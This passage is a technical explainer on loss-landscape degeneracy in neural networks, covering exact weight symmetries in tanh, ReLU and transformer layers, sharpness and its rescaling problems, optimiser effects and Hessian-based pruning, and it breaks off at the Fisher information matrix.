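# Loss-landscape degeneracy, weight symmetries and the local interaction basis

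## Weights, functions and flat directions

A neural network's loss landscape is degenerate when many nearby settings of its weights give the same, or almost the same, loss or behaviour. This matters to mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's weights and internal activity to work out which algorithm it runs. If two quite different settings compute the same function, an explanation based directly on one of them may describe an accident of training. Researchers have known since the 1990s that different settings can compute exactly the same function. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proposed removing whatever is arbitrary in the weights and studying what is left. Most of them worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

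### The basic vocabulary

A neural network takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of *weights*, adds a second list of numbers (the *biases*), and usually applies a nonlinear function to each entry, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers a layer outputs are its *activations*, which depend on the network's input, while the weights are fixed after training. Each position in the list of activations is a *neuron*. A setting of all the weights and biases is a *parameterisation* of the function the network computes.

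The *loss* is a number that measures how badly the network does on a dataset, such as the average squared difference between its outputs and the right answers. Training lowers the loss by making many small adjustments to the weights. Each possible setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the loss landscape is the surface whose height above each point is the loss at that setting.

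A layer's activations form a vector, and the same vector can have different coordinates. A *change of basis* multiplies the activations by an invertible matrix C, and multiplying the next layer's weights by the inverse of C cancels the change. In a purely linear network every invertible C works, as *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains, so the network's function gives no reason to prefer the hidden neurons as coordinates. With a ReLU between the layers, most choices of C would change the function, but transformers still have many exact symmetries of this kind in their attention layers.

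*Principal component analysis* (PCA) picks one of these bases: perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along each. It multiplies every activation vector by its own transpose, averages the resulting matrices over the dataset to get a *Gram matrix*, and finds the eigenvectors of that matrix, which are the directions it only stretches. Each eigenvalue (the stretch factor) equals the mean squared activation along its eigenvector. Textbook PCA subtracts the mean activation first, but Bushnaq and colleagues skip this step. Suppose two neurons always carry the same value, and the square of that value averages 1. All four entries of the Gram matrix are then 1, and its eigenvalues are 2 along the direction (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1), because the activations on this dataset have no component along (1, −1).

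*Singular value decomposition* does a similar job for any matrix, square or not. It breaks the matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). The stretch factors are the singular values, and the number of nonzero ones is the matrix's rank. The decomposition gives the same directions as PCA when the matrix has one row of activations per input.

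Two matrices of derivatives come up often. The *Jacobian* contains the derivatives of one layer's activations with respect to an earlier layer's, on a given input. For a linear layer, it is the weight matrix. With ReLUs, it depends on the input, because the input determines which neurons are inactive, and inactive neurons don't pass on small changes. The *Hessian* contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights, and its eigenvalues measure curvature. At a minimum, a step of length t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about λt²/2.

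The last term is *superposition*, which means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Features are properties of the input that a network represents, and interpretability researchers often think of them as directions in activation space. A layer with two neurons has room for two perpendicular directions. It can also hold three at 120 degrees to each other, but then they interfere, and reading off one feature also picks up minus half of each of the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated arrangements like this in small ReLU networks but left it very unclear how far the result carries over to real ones. Superposition is awkward to detect in a real layer because, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the result depends on which list of features one tests, how much error one tolerates and what kind of decoder one allows.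 Superposition also limits what any change of basis can do. A basis has exactly as many directions as the layer has dimensions, so no basis for a two-neuron layer can give each of three features its own axis.

### A network with two weights

The smallest network with a hidden layer has one input, one hidden neuron and one output. Without biases or nonlinearities it computes f(x) = w₂·w₁·x. Let the task be to return the input unchanged, so the target is f(x) = x. The squared error on one input is (w₁w₂ − 1)²x², and if x² averages 1 over the data, the loss is

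L(w₁, w₂) = (w₁w₂ − 1)².

Every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, such as (1, 1), (2, 0.5) or (10, 0.1), is therefore a perfect solution. All of these solutions compute the same function on every input.

The Hessian has diagonal entries 2w₂² and 2w₁² and off-diagonal entries 4w₁w₂ − 2. On the curve, w₁w₂ = 1, so the off-diagonal entries equal 2 and the determinant is 4w₁²w₂² − 4 = 0. One eigenvalue is therefore zero, and the other equals the trace, 2(w₁² + w₂²). The eigenvector for the zero eigenvalue is (w₁, −w₂), which is tangent to the curve, and the eigenvector for the nonzero one is (w₂, w₁), which is perpendicular to it.

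| | at (1, 1) | at (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Function | f(x) = x | f(x) = x |
| Hessian eigenvalues | 0 and 4 | 0 and 200.02 |
| Loss after adding 0.1 to w₁ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Loss after adding 0.1 to w₂ | 0.01 | 1 |
| Loss after raising either weight by 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Loss after deleting either weight | 1 | 1 |

The size of a single weight is uninformative by itself. At (10, 0.1) the first weight is a hundred times the second, but deleting either does the same damage, and changing the small weight by a fixed amount does far more damage than changing the large one by the same amount. Ranking the weights by magnitude would therefore wrongly mark the first as the important one. The product w₁w₂ is more informative because it is an *invariant quantity*, meaning that it stays constant along the curve.

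Raw curvature is no better. The steep eigenvalue grows fiftyfold between two settings that give the same output for every input, and it grows without limit further along the curve. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved the same for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Multiplying the incoming weights by a positive number α and dividing the outgoing ones by α leaves the function unchanged, but at any minimum where the Hessian is not zero, the choice of α can make its largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. They were challenging the popular idea that flat minima generalise better to new data. For deep linear networks, *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) shows that the sharpness of a minimum can be arbitrarily high when one of the weight matrices is small enough, as at (10, 0.1). The sum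 of the eigenvalues does not help either, because *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) shows that a linear change of weight coordinates can bring it to a prescribed value while the ratios between the eigenvalues stay fixed.

The ordinary Hessian is still useful for understanding training. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) grants that curvature may be a poor guide to generalisation, but points out that it still governs how stochastic gradient descent moves. In the example, plain gradient descent is stable for step sizes up to 0.5 near (1, 1), but only up to about 0.01 near (10, 0.1). The eigenvalue 200.02 therefore matters for training from the second point, even though it isn't a property of the function.

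The rescaling leaves the Hessian's number of zero eigenvalues unchanged. In Dinh and colleagues' formula, the rescaled Hessian is the old one multiplied on both sides by an invertible diagonal matrix, which changes the sizes of the nonzero eigenvalues but not how many there are. Both columns of the table have one zero and one nonzero eigenvalue, and the one nonzero eigenvalue matches the single number, w₁w₂, that the function depends on. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) extends this result to a product of m weights, showing that the Hessian at a perfect solution has exactly one nonzero eigenvalue for any m.

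Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow*, found much the same count in a trained linear network with 750 weights. About 700 of its Hessian eigenvalues were within 0.001 of zero. That leaves 50, and 50 is how many numbers it takes to write down the matrix that the network computes. They also worked through the two-weight network and showed what decides where on the curve training ends up. If training takes infinitely small steps, w₁² − w₂² never changes, so the endpoint depends on the random starting weights as well as on the task. (Their printed formula for the steep eigenvalue, 2√(Q² + 4) with Q = w₁² − w₂², fits the loss used here. For their own loss, which has an extra factor of one half, it is twice too large.)

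Bushnaq and colleagues note that every free direction produces a zero eigenvalue, but not every zero eigenvalue comes from a free direction. At (1, 1) there is a free path, but it curves, so a straight step of length t in the flat direction raises the loss by t⁴/4. In other landscapes, a zero eigenvalue may correspond to no free path at all. Later work therefore replaces the count of zero eigenvalues with the learning coefficient, which measures how fast the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the tolerance on the loss shrinks.

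### Exact, data-only and approximate flatness

"Flat" can mean several things, and arguments about degeneracy go wrong when people slide from one to another.

Moving the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) leaves the output unchanged for every x, including values that never occurred in training. A change of weights like this is called a *weight symmetry*, or gauge freedom. It follows from the architecture alone, so one can find it without looking at any data.

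A change to the weights can leave a network's outputs the same on the dataset but alter them on other inputs. Suppose the next layer computes a·h₁ + b·h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the activations of the two neurons described earlier, which always have the same value on the dataset. The output there depends only on the sum a + b, so the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) give identical results. The weights can therefore move freely along (1, −1), the same direction in which PCA found no activity. But on a new input that sets the activations to (1, 0), the two pairs of weights give outputs of 0.5 and 3.

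Identical neurons are only one way to get this. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) gives a construction for a layer with more hidden neurons than the dataset has inputs. With k inputs, any change to one hidden neuron's incoming weights disturbs the output on all k of them, but adjusting the outgoing weights of k other neurons can cancel the disturbance. If the k-by-k matrix of those neurons' activations on the inputs is invertible, exactly one adjustment does this. The cancellation may not hold on inputs outside the set.

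**Approximate flatness** depends on a tolerance. Adding 0.1 to w₁ at (10, 0.1) raises the loss by 0.0001, so that direction counts as flat with a tolerance of 0.001 but not with a tolerance of 0.00001. Flatness in real networks is mostly approximate. Bushnaq and colleagues remark that the Gram matrix of a real layer's activations never has eigenvalues of exactly zero, only small ones. But approximate flatness, like raw curvature, can differ between weights that give the same function. The same step of 0.1 from (1, 1) raises the loss a hundred times as much as it does from (10, 0.1). A claim that a direction is approximately flat therefore needs a dataset, a tolerance and a stated way of measuring how far the weights moved.

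A change of weights can also leave the loss the same while changing the function the network computes. This can't happen along the curve in the two-weight example, because the loss there is zero and only one function achieves that. But most trained networks make mistakes, and a change of weights could fix the error on one input and introduce an equal error on another, which would change the function but not the average loss. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the changed network's outputs with those of the original network instead of with the correct answers.

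### What might remain

Bushnaq and colleagues asked whether removing the arbitrary part of the weights would leave a readable description of the computation. They thought it likely, because they suspected that weights with no effect on the output hide the computation's structure.

With two weights, removing the spurious flatness is trivial, since only the number 1 remains. In *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, Dong and Cheng (2026) remove it in a richer case by treating all equivalent settings of the weights as a single point and measuring curvature between such points. Their most explicit example is a network whose hidden neurons square their inputs, where a single symmetric matrix contains everything the function depends on.

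That matrix is free of arbitrary choices, but it isn't obviously an explanation. For example, a network of this kind can compute x₁² + x₂² with one neuron reading x₁ and another reading x₂, or with one reading (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and another reading (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Squaring and adding gives the same total in both versions, and the matrix is the same. The matrix therefore can't show whether the network "really" uses the separate inputs or their sum and difference, because removing the arbitrary choices also removed that distinction. Describing the network in terms of features requires choosing coordinates again, by some further criterion. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for coordinates in which few features in neighbouring layers interact, and the local interaction basis is a practical attempt to find them.

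## Exact weight symmetries, from 1990 to present-day transformers

Rescaling the weights of the two-weight network from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) is one of several kinds of weight changes that preserve a network's function exactly. Which of these a network allows depends mostly on its nonlinearity and on whether its architecture multiplies two weight matrices with nothing nonlinear in between.

### Swaps, sign flips and rescalings

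In 1990 Robert Hecht-Nielsen described the symmetries of networks whose hidden neurons apply tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Swapping two hidden neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output, because the next layer adds up their contributions. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the sign of a neuron's incoming weights and bias reverses the sign of its activation, and reversing the sign of its outgoing weights cancels this change. A layer of H neurons therefore has H!·2ᴴ equivalent weight settings, or about 3.7 billion for ten neurons. In *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993) showed that these changes form a group (combining or undoing them gives another change of the same kind). They used the group's structure to describe smaller regions of weight space that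 are sufficient for a search.

Hecht-Nielsen had asked whether there were any other symmetries. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that a tanh network with one hidden layer has none, provided that no neuron in it is redundant. If two neurons have identical incoming weights and biases, for example, weight can be moved between their outgoing connections without changing the network's output. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (1993) extended the result to deep tanh networks. It assumes that the biases in a layer are nonzero and differ in absolute value, and that the ratios of certain weights avoid a list of simple fractions. Almost all settings of the weights and biases satisfy these conditions, and if two such settings give the same output, they differ only by swaps and sign flips. According to the summary of earlier literature in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal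 Nonlinearities* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2019), the function should determine the architecture, weights and biases under such conditions, up to symmetries that come from the nonlinearity.

ReLU networks have the rescaling symmetry that Dinh and colleagues used instead of the sign-flip symmetry, because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive α. The rescaling applies to a neuron's bias as well as its incoming weights. This symmetry is continuous, so every hidden ReLU neuron contributes a flat direction, whereas the equivalent weight settings of a tanh network without redundant neurons are isolated points. The forum post *Swap and Scale* calls swaps and rescalings "trivial" symmetries because they exist at every setting of the weights.

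Deep ReLU networks can have other symmetries, which Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) call hidden in *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks*. A simple example is a neuron in the second hidden layer whose incoming weights and bias are all negative. Its inputs come from ReLUs, so they are never negative, and the neuron outputs zero whatever the network's input. Its incoming weights and bias can change in any direction without affecting the network's function, as long as they stay negative. Two neurons in the same layer whose incoming weights and biases are all positive are always active, so together they act as a linear layer, and any small enough change of basis between them also preserves the function.

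Grigsby and colleagues proved that if no layer of a network is narrower than the input, some parameter settings have no hidden symmetries. In their experiments on randomly initialised networks, hidden symmetries became more common with depth and less common with width. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) claims in its title that such settings exist more broadly, but a network that has them can also have many settings with hidden symmetries. Work to classify the symmetries of ReLU networks was still under way in 2026, when *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) cited a complete classification only for shallow networks.

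### The symmetries of a transformer

A transformer language model keeps a vector of d numbers for every token (a word or part of a word) in its input. These vectors are the *residual stream*. Each layer reads them and adds its output back to them.

*Attention heads* move information between tokens. If token vectors are rows, a head calculates how strongly token i attends to token j from the score

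xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ,

where W_Q is the query matrix and W_K the key matrix. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Token i then receives xⱼ W_V W_O from each token j, multiplied by the corresponding weight, where W_V and W_O are the value and output matrices. After attention comes an MLP, an ordinary network with one hidden layer that processes each token separately.

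The attention scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix G, replacing W_Q with W_Q G and W_K with W_K(G⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this product unchanged, because G and its inverse cancel. The same symmetry applies to W_V and W_O. Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, combined these symmetries with the reorderings into one group for a complete language model. They build networks that take other networks' weights as input, and such a network wastes capacity if it has to learn which weight settings are equivalent.

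The table gives the main symmetries for one layer. GL(n) is the group of invertible n×n matrices, O(n) the group of rotations and reflections, and Sₙ the group of reorderings of n items. A head's queries and keys have d_k entries, and its values have d_v.

| Component | Transformation | Group | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key matrices | W_Q → W_Q G, W_K → W_K(G⁻¹)ᵀ | GL(d_k) for each head | W_Q W_Kᵀ |
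| Value and output matrices | W_V → W_V G, W_O → G⁻¹W_O | GL(d_v) for each head | W_V W_O |
| Heads | Reorder them | S_H for H heads | The set of heads, ignoring order |
| ReLU MLP | Reorder neurons; multiply incoming weights by c > 0 and divide outgoing ones by c | Sₘ for m neurons, and one positive number for each | Outer product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights |
| GELU MLP | Reorder neurons | Sₘ | Each neuron's own weights |
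| SwiGLU MLP | Reorder neurons; multiply "up" weights by c ≠ 0 and divide outgoing ones by c | Sₘ, and one nonzero number for each neuron | Gate weights; outer product of "up" and outgoing weights |
| Normalisation gains | Multiply a coordinate's gain and shift by c ≠ 0 and divide the weights that read it by c | One nonzero number for each coordinate | Gain times the weights that read it |
| Residual stream, with gains folded in | Rotate everything written to it and undo the rotation wherever a layer reads it | O(d), shared by all layers | Dot products between token vectors |

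François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, give the query and key matrices a smaller group. They allow only a rotation that acts on both in the same way, arguing that a general change of basis would alter the dot product between query and key. That is true if both matrices change in the same way, but the inverse in the key's transformation keeps the dot product unchanged. Their rotations are the special case in which G equals the transpose of its own inverse.

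Newer designs remove part of this freedom. *Rotary position embeddings* (RoPE) split the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. G now cancels only if it commutes with all of these rotations, so it can only rotate and rescale each pair. For a head with 64 query entries, this reduces the freedom from 4,096 dimensions to 64. The freedom in the value and output matrices is unaffected, because RoPE rotates only queries and keys. Under *grouped-query attention*, several query heads share one key and one value matrix, so all the heads in a group must use the same G. Some models also normalise each query and key to a fixed length, which removes the freedom to make one larger and the other smaller.

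An MLP's weight symmetries depend on its nonlinearity. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU but lacks its scaling property, so a GELU layer's only symmetries come from reordering its hidden neurons. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) therefore leaves GELU layers out of a method that rescales pairs of weight matrices. SwiGLU multiplies two projections of the input, a "gate" that passes through a nonlinear function and an "up" projection that doesn't. A neuron's "up" weights can therefore be multiplied by a nonzero constant if its outgoing weights are divided by the same constant, but its gate weights can't be rescaled this way.

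The symmetry in the last row of the table requires adjusting the weights first, because the model normalises each token vector before a layer reads it. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. A rotation preserves the vector's length, so it doesn't affect the division, but the gains act on individual coordinates. Folding the gains into the weights applied to the normalised vector makes every rotation of the residual stream a symmetry. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so the rotation must leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged unless one also moves the subtraction into the earlier weights.

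François and Ravera warn that LayerNorm, biases and the MLP's nonlinearity generally reduce the symmetry of a full transformer block. Only normalisation is an obstacle to rotating the residual stream, because biases can rotate with everything else and the nonlinearity acts on hidden neurons, after the incoming weights have undone the rotation.

### The count for GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which makes 144 heads, and its queries, keys and values all have 64 entries. Each head therefore has 64² = 4,096 free directions from its query and key matrices and another 4,096 from its value and output matrices. In total that is

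144 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648

exact flat directions, provided that the matrices have full rank. This is about 1.4% of the model's 85 million non-embedding weights, or one twenty-fourth of the weights in its attention layers. With the narrower group that François and Ravera use, the total would be 880,128. With RoPE, a model of the same size would have 599,040.

The total is a lower bound. Wolanowsky and colleagues point out that their group isn't the largest possible, since it omits the rescaling of normalisation gains, for example. That rescaling adds 768 directions for each of the 24 normalisation layers inside GPT-2's blocks. The key biases add 64 more for each head. A key bias shifts all of a token's attention scores by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output, so these biases have no effect. GPT-2's MLPs add no directions because they use GELU. Rotations of the residual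 stream don't count either, because GPT-2 as trained has a separate gain for each coordinate. A general rotation would turn those gains into a full matrix, which the architecture has no place to store.

So the exact symmetries that hold for all settings account for a small part of a transformer's weights. If a large share of the weights is redundant, most of that redundancy must depend on the data or be approximate.

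### What the symmetries leave fixed

The products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O don't change under any choice of G, so their singular values and singular vectors don't change either. Rotating the residual stream rotates the singular vectors but leaves the singular values the same.

The singular values and vectors of W_Q alone, however, depend on the choice of G. Suppose a head works in two dimensions, with W_Q equal to the identity and W_K diagonal with entries 3 and 1. Their product has singular values 3 and 1, so the first axis matters most for the scores. If G is diagonal with entries 1 and 10, the new W_Q has entries 1 and 10, and the new W_K has entries 3 and 0.1. The product is the same, but anyone who looked only at the new W_Q would conclude that the second axis was ten times as important as the first. Multiplying by G only changes the basis within the subspace that W_Q reads from, so the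 subspace is still meaningful but the basis isn't.

The norm of a single matrix, the norm of its gradient and the curvature also vary under these symmetries. Suppose scale can be moved between matrices A and B without changing the network's output. Multiplying A by c and B by 1/c then divides A's gradient by c and multiplies B's gradient by c. It also divides the curvature within A by c² and multiplies the curvature within B by c². The product of a matrix's norm and its gradient's norm stays the same under this rescaling, but can change under a general G.

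Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, ran into a similar problem with the *Jacobian lens*, an interpretability tool that averages the Jacobian from one layer's residual stream to the last. For any positive factor per layer, there is a network with the same function whose residual stream is larger by that factor. The averaged Jacobian changes with the factors, so Mazaheri disqualified any measurement that depends on its overall size and took every reading after the model's final normalisation. (An ordinary transformer adds each layer's input to its output with a fixed coefficient of 1, so it can't absorb factors that differ from layer to layer. The comparison is therefore with a slightly different architecture, not another setting of the same weights.)

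### Replies to the argument about sharpness

The equivalent minima Dinh and colleagues describe make the same predictions on new data however sharp they are, so raw sharpness can't determine how well a network generalises. Their argument doesn't rule out every measure of flatness, and one response has been to look for measures that rescaling doesn't change.

One way to make sharpness invariant under rescaling is to measure changes to the weights relative to their size. In the two-weight network, changing w₁ by a fraction δ₁ and w₂ by a fraction δ₂ from any point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 gives a loss of ((1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) − 1)². If both fractions are at most 10%, the worst loss is 0.0441, whether the weights start at (1, 1) or (10, 0.1).

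It isn't invariant under the larger symmetries of attention. If each weight may change by at most 10% of its value, a weight of zero can't change at all, but a change of basis can make that weight nonzero and so allow it to change. Treating all equivalent settings as a single point, as Dong and Cheng do, avoids this problem. François and Ravera cite earlier work that defines sharpness in this way for the value and output matrices of attention heads. Invariance only removes Dinh and colleagues' objection, and experiments are still needed to test whether an invariant sharpness predicts generalisation.

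### Why training depends on the choice

Training can make two equivalent weight settings compute different functions. Gradient descent subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient from each weight. Multiplying A by c > 1 and dividing B by c makes A's gradient c times smaller and B's gradient c times larger. Relative to the size of each matrix, A's update is therefore divided by c² and B's is multiplied by c². After one step, the original and rescaled networks generally no longer compute the same function.

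Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, divides each weight's average gradient by an estimate of the gradient's typical size. This makes the step independent of the gradient's scale, but the weights still differ in size, so a factor of c remains. Kim gives the example of the loss (ab)²/2. With a step size of 0.01, one Adam step from (1, 1) reduces the product ab from 1 to 0.98. The same step from (1000, 0.001) subtracts 0.01 from both numbers, which makes the product about −9 and raises the loss from 0.5 to about 40.

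Kim proved that this is a general problem for optimisers that update each matrix using only that matrix's own gradients. To keep two equivalent networks equivalent at a shared learning rate, such an optimiser would have to take steps c times larger when the gradients are c times smaller. Gradient descent takes smaller steps when the gradients are smaller, while Adam and Lion (which uses only the sign of each update) take steps of about the same size.

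Kim tested how much this matters in practice by training small language models from deliberately unbalanced starting weights. Kim rescaled the pairs in layer ℓ, counting from zero, by a factor of e^(0.2ℓ), which is about 100 in the last layer of a 24-layer model. To correct the imbalance, Kim rescaled each pair at regular intervals so that both matrices had the same norm, which leaves the function unchanged. Kim compared the models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and used seven random seeds for each comparison.

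| Experiment | Not rescaled | Rescaled | Rescaled, then rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101M weights, AdamW, query and key matrices only | 22.88 | 23.28 | 22.90 |
| 101M weights, Lion, all pairs | 24.15 | 58.32 | 23.86 |
| 123.8M weights, AdamW, all pairs, resumed from a checkpoint | 20.84 | 24.62 | 20.85 |

AdamW is a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. In the Lion runs, each rebalancing corrected only half the imbalance. In the checkpoint experiment, rescaling changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001 at the restart, but five thousand steps later it had raised perplexity by almost four points.

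These are large effects, but they come from large and artificial imbalances. Rebalancing made almost no difference to AdamW runs that started from ordinary settings. In the first experiment, it raised perplexity by 0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.034. Some imbalance does arise naturally during training, and in deep layers of the public model Pythia 410M, query and key norms come to differ by a factor of up to about 6. Rebalancing also fixes only one number for each pair of matrices. A GPT-2 head's query and key matrices have 4,096 free directions, so two balanced settings can still differ in the other 4,095.

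Whether two networks related by a symmetry stay equivalent during training depends on how the optimiser measures a step. Plain gradient descent uses ordinary distance in weight space, which swaps, sign flips and rotations preserve, so networks related by these symmetries stay equivalent. Rescaling changes distances and breaks the equivalence. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so rotations also break the equivalence, but swaps and sign flips do not.

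A layer has a *privileged basis* if the architecture or training distinguishes its coordinate axes from other directions. The hidden neurons of an MLP have one because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons but doesn't guarantee it. The architecture gives the values inside an attention head no privileged basis, and RoPE gives the queries and keys preferred planes but no preferred axes within them. Rotations of the residual stream are symmetries once the normalisation gains are folded into adjacent weights, but training with Adam can still favour the coordinate axes. An unusual coordinate in the residual stream may therefore be an effect of the optimiser rather than something necessary for the model's computation.

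### Gradient rankings that change while the model does not

Researchers often use gradients to decide which parts of a trained network matter. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested whether these decisions stay the same when the weights change but the network's function does not. Kim rescaled the paired matrices of each attention head in a trained model by a different factor, checked that the predictions were the same, then recomputed the gradients and compared the resulting decisions with the original ones.

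Kim ran 66 such tests on individual layers of models trained for GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. In the median test, only one of the three heads with the largest gradients was still in the top three after rescaling. Some private training methods shrink any individual example's gradient that exceeds a threshold. In the median test, rescaling changed whether the gradient would be shrunk for 20.8% of examples.

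Rescaling had its largest effect on pruning. Kim used gradients to choose the least important 15% of heads in the whole model and removed them. For one model on a binary sentiment task, the rankings before and after rescaling agreed on 18 of the 22 heads to remove. The version pruned from the original weights had an accuracy of 50.92%, close to guessing, while the version pruned from the rescaled weights reached 94.84%, the largest gap in 14 tests. Mild rescalings also produced disagreement, with an accuracy gap of 17.89 percentage points on one task but less than one point on the sentiment task.

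If a and b are the squared gradient norms of a pair of matrices, rescaling by c changes their combined squared norm to ac² + b/c². This has a minimum of 2√(ab) but no maximum, so rescaling can raise any head's score without limit. A suitable choice of factor for each head can therefore produce any ranking of the heads without changing the function.

Some importance scores avoid this defect. The scale cancels in scores that multiply a weight or an activation by its own gradient. Older head-pruning methods often use derivatives with respect to a switch on the head, which also differ from the raw norms in these tests. Kim got the same top three heads before and after rescaling in all 66 tests with each of three alternatives: removing a head and measuring the effect, balancing the matrices before computing gradients, and multiplying each weight norm by its gradient norm.

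None of these tests used a general G, under which the last two alternatives can still change. For that case, Kim derived a score from the gradient of the loss with respect to the product of the two matrices, counting only changes that preserve the product's rank. In the two-weight network, this score reduces to the size of the loss's derivative with respect to w₁w₂. The score applies to the pair of matrices as a whole and can't rank individual coordinates within it, because the coordinates depend on the choice of G.

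A pruning score that is invariant to rescaling can still be a bad one. In Kim's pruning tests, the original and rescaled models always lost the same heads and had the same accuracy after balancing, but removing those heads sometimes still did serious damage.

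## Finding important weight directions from curvature, from 1990 on

Exact symmetries explain only a small part of a transformer's possible redundancy. Finding the rest requires measuring how the loss changes with the weights. Near a minimum, this change depends mainly on the loss's second derivatives, and researchers have used these since 1990 to decide which weights they can remove from a network.

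### Pruning with second derivatives

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, defined the *saliency* of a weight as the increase in training error when one sets that weight to zero. Deleting every weight in turn and re-evaluating the network took too long, so they estimated the increase from a Taylor expansion. They dropped the first-order terms, because the gradient is zero at a minimum. They also dropped all terms above second order, along with the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, which describe how pairs of weights interact. For a weight w with second derivative h, this leaves

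saliency = ½·h·w².

The two-weight network shows why the factor w² matters. At (10, 0.1), the second derivatives are 0.02 for the first weight and 200 for the second, so ranking by curvature alone would put the second far above the first. But both saliencies equal 1, which is the loss after deleting either weight. Both saliencies are also 1 at (1, 1), so rescaling the weights between these two points changes the curvature but not the saliencies.

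Le Cun and colleagues tried the method on a handwritten-digit recognition network with 2,578 free parameters. Their predictions of the error were good until they had deleted about 800 parameters, or 30%, after which the neglected terms became too large. With retraining, they could delete about 60% of the parameters with almost no loss of performance.

Ignoring interactions is a serious problem when weights can compensate for each other. Suppose the next layer has to output the shared activation of the two neurons that always activate equally. If their outgoing weights are a and b, the loss is (a + b − 1)². At (3, −2) the saliencies are 9 and 4, which correctly give the increase in loss from deleting each weight while the other stays fixed. But if the other weight may change to 1, deletion doesn't increase the loss.

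Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, allowed for this. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes one weight and adjusts all the others to keep the error as low as possible. With H for the Hessian, the saliency of weight q becomes

w_q² / (2·[H⁻¹]_qq),

where [H⁻¹]_qq is the q-th diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian. If H is diagonal, this reduces to ½·h·w². If it has zero eigenvalues, it has no inverse, so Hassibi and Stork added a small constant to its diagonal. In the example with duplicate neurons, the saliencies then fall almost to zero, as they should.

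Every Hessian that Hassibi and Stork examined was strongly non-diagonal. They trained nine-weight networks to compute XOR (which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1), and Optimal Brain Surgeon removed a harmless weight every time. Ranking weights by magnitude or by ½·h·w², where w is the weight and h is its diagonal entry in the Hessian, sometimes removed a weight that the network needed, and retraining could not repair the damage. On the three MONK's problems, which are small logic benchmarks, Optimal Brain Surgeon cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 without reducing accuracy. Hassibi and Stork suggested that people might be able to recover the rules behind the data from networks this small.

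A Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so the 85 million non-embedding weights of GPT-2 small give about 7 × 10¹⁵ entries, too many to store in practice. Later methods therefore need an approximation that keeps some interactions between weights without storing them all.

### Hessian, Gauss-Newton and Fisher

Let f be the network's output vector, J the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the weights, and C the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The chain rule splits the Hessian into two parts:

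H = mean(JᵀCJ) + mean(Σₖ gₖ∇²fₖ),

where gₖ is the derivative of the loss with respect to output k and ∇²fₖ contains that output's second derivatives with respect to the weights. The means run over the dataset. The first part is the *Gauss-Newton matrix*, G. It treats the outputs as if they were linear in the weights, and for the usual losses it has no negative eigenvalues. The second part is a residual that can contribute curvature of either sign.

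In the two-weight network, G differs from the Hessian H only off the diagonal, where G has 2w₁w₂ and H has 4w₁w₂ − 2. The two matrices are therefore equal wherever w₁w₂ = 1. At (0, 0), H has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so the loss falls in one direction, but G is zero and can't be used to find that direction.

The *Fisher information matrix* measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights. It is

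F = E[∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ],

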